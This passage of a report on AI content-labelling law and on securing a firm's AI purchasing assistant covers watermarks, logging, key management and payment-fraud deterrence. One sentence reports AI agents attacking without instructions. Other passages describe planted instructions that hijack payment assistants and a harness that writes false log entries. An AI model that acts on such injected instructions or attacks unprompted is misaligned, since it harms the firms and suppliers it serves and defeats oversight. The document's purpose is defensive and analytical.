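By November 18, 266 organisations had signed at least one section of the Code, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney or DeepSeek. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 if it covers them, and they must show that their own methods are adequate. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, though Faegre Drinker stresses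 that it is not a safe harbour and that authorities can still investigate signatories.

### What this means for the purchasing assistant

The European Commission's July guidelines on Article 50 (2026) give examples close to the firm's case. An assistant for trained procurement staff doesn't need to announce that it is an AI system, because they already know. But the supplier's employees do need to be told, and one suggested method is an AI label at the top of the email. Faegre Drinker adds that an agent must identify the person or organisation it acts for.

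A thief can copy such a label as easily as a logo. The guidelines therefore also mention verifiable credentials, such as attestations held in the EU's digital identity wallets, which could prove an agent's identity and authority. Until suppliers can check these credentials routinely, the signature on the email is better evidence of who sent it.

The marking duty covers less of the assistant's work. A 300-token email to the supplier needs a watermark, because the exception for business applications covers only technical output that stays inside the company. A 120-token email doesn't need one under the Code. The guidelines also exclude short sequences of numbers, such as the account number in a payment request, and messages between machines that no person reads, such as an order that the firm's agent sends directly to the supplier's agent.

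### Logging duties and the Omnibus

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers have a similar duty. Neither article requires hash chains, outside timestamps or any other way to detect an edit, so an ordinary text file could satisfy them.

The Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

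An assistant that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the firm may never have to keep logs under these articles. It should still keep them, and for longer than six months, because a supplier may not query a missing payment until the end of the financial year.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, but not to text generators. Since August 2, 2026, providers of these generators have had to embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, and to offer a free detector. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and show users what they find. Platforms may not knowingly remove that data if keeping it is technically feasible. From January 1, 2028, makers of new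 cameras and phones must let users add a disclosure to what they capture.

The platform rule could fix much of the poor labelling that Indicator found in its audits. But unless platforms check signatures first, the rule could also lead them to display manipulated metadata to more people, a risk that Young and colleagues describe.

China's labelling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on AI content that might mislead the public, plus hidden metadata that names the provider and gives the content a number. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must keep a record of that user for at least six months. If the file is later used in a fraud, investigators could use its number to trace the user. The rules also forbid maliciously deleting, altering or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so.

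### What "technically feasible" means

Critics often object that marking laws require marks more durable than any known method can provide. California's act requires the hidden disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Article 50 requires technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and the European Commission's guidelines define robustness as including resistance to deliberate attacks. Zhang and colleagues' proof suggests that no watermark can fully meet this standard, and tests of text watermarks show how far current ones fall short.

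Both laws require these qualities only as far as is technically feasible, which addresses the objection. Under the guidelines, a method is feasible if a company could implement it with technology available today. Providers don't have to invent new methods or adopt experimental ones. The test is the same for every provider, so a small company can't use its lack of skill or money as an excuse. A method's cost can count when its benefit would be small.

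This makes the laws possible to obey, but it also lets a provider comply by using a watermark that a paraphrasing program can remove. The European Commission promises in its Q&A, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, to review the Code at least every two years. Young and colleagues recommend raising legal expectations as methods improve. In *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI supports the Code but asks for enough flexibility to reflect the limits of current techniques. A firm that wants to rely on a provider's mark should ask for the mark's measured error rates, because the firm can infer little about them from legal compliance.

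The clause doesn't settle another conflict, over how open detectors should be. The guidelines say that people who may encounter the content must be able to check it, ideally with software on their own devices. But OpenAI and Anthropic limit their text detectors to approved organisations, and an attacker could query a detector on their own computer without limit. Authorities will have to decide how much openness to require. For text, there seems to be a good case for accepting restricted access until someone finds a watermark that survives unlimited testing against its detector.

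### When tampering pays

Nobody fined under these laws would be the thief who changed the account number. To judge whether a measure would deter that thief, the firm can compare the thief's expected gain with the expected cost. Tampering pays when:

pG > C + qL

Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain, *C* is the cost of the attempt, *q* is the chance of being identified, and *L* is the average penalty after identification. As a hypothetical example, suppose *p* is 0.5, *G* is 20,000 euros, *C* is 500 euros and *L* is 100,000 euros. The expected gain is 10,000 euros. If *q* is 0.02, the expected cost is 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 euros, so the thief expects a profit of 7,500 euros. If better records raise *q* to 0.1, the expected cost is 10,500 euros and the thief expects to lose 500 euros.

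The firm could also change one of the other values and leave *q* at 0.02:

| Value | At the start | Where the attack stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Gain, *G* | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of the attempt, *C* | 500 | 8,000 |
| Chance of identification, *q* | 0.02 | 0.095 |
| Penalty, *L* | 100,000 | 475,000 |

The firm cannot control the penalty, and it would struggle to raise the cost of an attempt sixteenfold with the technical measures available. Researchers forged one text watermark for under $50, and the equipment for extracting attestation keys costs less than $1,000. Marks and attestation may stop a careless thief, but neither price would discourage someone who expects to steal 20,000 euros.

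A higher *q* deters thieves only if identification leads to punishment. If prosecutors pursue half of the thieves that investigators identify, *L* falls to 50,000, and a thief still expects to gain 4,500 euros even when *q* is 0.1. Thieves must also believe that the risk has risen, so a secret logging system may help catch a thief but won't deter any. The firm can tell suppliers that it records and checks every change of bank account without revealing how.

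For a thief in a country that won't investigate or extradite, *L* is close to zero, so the attack pays whenever *pG* exceeds 500 euros, however good the firm's evidence is. The formula also fails for people who don't want money, such as a spy or an employee with a grudge. It can't be applied directly to AI agents that attack without instructions, as OpenAI's did in July, because a legal penalty can influence only the company that runs them.

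Mass attacks need a separate calculation. Suppose a thief spends 500 euros emailing the planted instruction to 10,000 assistants, hijacks about 20 of them, and steals 400,000 euros in total. Even if the police were certain to identify the thief, a penalty of 100,000 euros would leave a large profit. Courts might impose a harsher penalty for 20 thefts, but firms can do more about this attack by reducing *p* and *G*.

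### Keeping signing keys safe

Evidence can raise *q* only if a thief can't forge it, and that depends on who can use the signing keys. If the firm signs the assistant's email and logs with separate keys but stores both as files on the server that runs the assistant, an intruder can copy them and produce false emails with matching log entries.

A hardware security module generates a private key, keeps it inside and signs what authorised programs submit. An intruder on the mail server can't copy the key, but can use the module to sign false emails for as long as the break-in lasts. The firm should restrict which programs can request signatures and keep a count of requests on a separate system. If the module signed 212 emails on a day when the mail server sent 209, the firm needs to investigate the three extra signatures.

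A company that generates images on its own servers can keep the key in such a module and stop using it within minutes of a theft. A camera that signs without an internet connection has to carry its key, so its owner can spend months trying to extract or misuse the key. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline devices can't support high-confidence results and that makers should build secure enclaves into the hardware. An enclave protects the key from copying, but the device can still sign something it shouldn't, as the Nikon camera did.

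A firm can also split a key so that no single machine or employee can sign alone. In the toy RSA example, the private key was 7 and the invoice's digest was 4. Suppose one computer holds 3, another holds 4, and neither holds 7:

1. The first computer calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 31.
2. The second calculates 4⁴ = 256, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 25.
3. The firm multiplies the two results to get 775, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 16.

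This is the same signature as before, and the supplier checks it with the same public key. A thief would need to break into both computers. But losing either part makes the key unusable, so firms often prefer schemes in which any two of three parts are enough.

Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule. If the firm replaces its email key every three months, a thief who copies one can use it for at most three months, unless they still have access and copy the next one. The firm should publish the new key before using it and leave the old one in the DNS for about a week, so recipients can verify delayed messages.

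The firm needs to rehearse revocation because it depends on other people's software. Once a year, it could sign a test file, revoke the test certificate and measure how long each of its validators keeps accepting the file. The case of the revoked Nikon certificate suggests that some validators will never reject the file unless their settings are changed. During the rehearsal, the firm should also check who can revoke a key outside working hours and whether a replacement is ready. Otherwise, an employee may delay revoking a stolen key for fear of stopping all of the firm's mail.

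### A design for the firm

Suppose the firm pays 6,000 invoices a year, 200 of them to new or changed accounts, and an hour of staff time costs 40 euros. It already meets its legal duties by labelling the assistant's emails and using a model whose provider adds watermarks. It could then adopt these measures in order:

| Measure | Attack it makes dearer | Running cost | Test | What stays exposed |
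|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay only accounts on the vendor list, and phone the supplier before adding or changing one | False invoices, hijacked mailboxes, planted account numbers | 15 minutes per change, or 2,000 euros a year | Send staged requests to change an account | A thief who also controls the supplier's phone |
| 2. Limit the first payment to a new account to 4,000 euros until the supplier confirms receiving it | Any single large theft | An extra transfer and call for larger invoices | Try to pay 4,001 euros | Theft of the first payment |
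| 3. Keep original emails and raw model output, and timestamp their hashes outside the firm | Destroying or rewriting evidence | Storage and about an hour a month | Reconstruct a random payment from three months ago | Records that were false from the start |
| 4. Enforce DMARC, and give the assistant its own email key | Forged sender addresses | A few hours a year | Send a forged email from outside | Lookalike domains, hijacked mailboxes |
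| 5. Label untrusted data and restrict the assistant's tools | Prompt injection | Tasks that return to staff | Hire testers who revise their attacks after each failure | Misleading summaries |
| 6. Run a second writer that also records payments at the gateway | False entries by the harness | Roughly double the log storage, plus upkeep of its rules | Make a test harness log 9902 for a payment to 4417 | An operator who rewrites both records |
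| 7. Connect directly to the model's provider, or use a relay with attestation | Altered replies, substituted models | The reseller's discount | Compare replies with the official service | The provider itself |

The first two measures come first because they reduce *p* and *G*, which lowers the expected gain even for a thief nobody can punish. If the phone call stops nine attempts in ten, *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the expected gain falls to 1,000 euros. The attack is then unprofitable for a thief who risks a penalty, but still profitable for a thief abroad whose only cost is the 500 euros. Also limiting the first payment to 4,000 euros cuts the expected gain to 200 euros, which makes the attack unprofitable for both.

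They also cost much less than they save. If the firm faces one serious attempt a year, the phone calls alone cost 2,000 euros and reduce its expected annual loss from 10,000 euros to 1,000. Neither measure depends on AI or cryptography.

The thief who emails 10,000 firms would still make money, because each email costs only five cents. If a planted instruction works 0.2% of the time and one in ten of those that work gets past the phone call, an email aimed at a 4,000-euro payment brings in 80 cents on average. The firm can't deter that thief, but it can afford to lose an average of 80 cents per email.

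The third measure should start in the same week as the first two, even though it prevents nothing. The firm can buy better software after a theft, but it can't recover deleted emails or model responses it never saved.

The order of the remaining measures depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. The fifth measure can wait if the assistant only drafts payment requests and a clerk types in the account number, but it should be in place before the firm switches on an assistant that sends payments without a clerk. A firm that reaches its model through an unofficial reseller should move the seventh measure near the top, since ending that arrangement takes little work and removes a party that can alter every reply.

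The staged requests in the first test have to look real to the clerks. With the supplier's agreement, the firm could send some from the supplier's actual mailbox, because a test that uses only clumsy forgeries would make the phone calls seem more reliable than they are. The firm should count how many staged requests end with a changed account, not how many clerks felt suspicious. After 20 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the assumed 5%, the firm would need 59 tests without a failure, which would take almost five years at one test a month.

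Two employees working together could still defeat most of this design, one by adding account 9902 to the vendor list and the other by claiming to have phoned the supplier. The firm can make that harder by having its telephone system record the number dialed and the length of each call, and having someone else check those records each month against the changes to the list.
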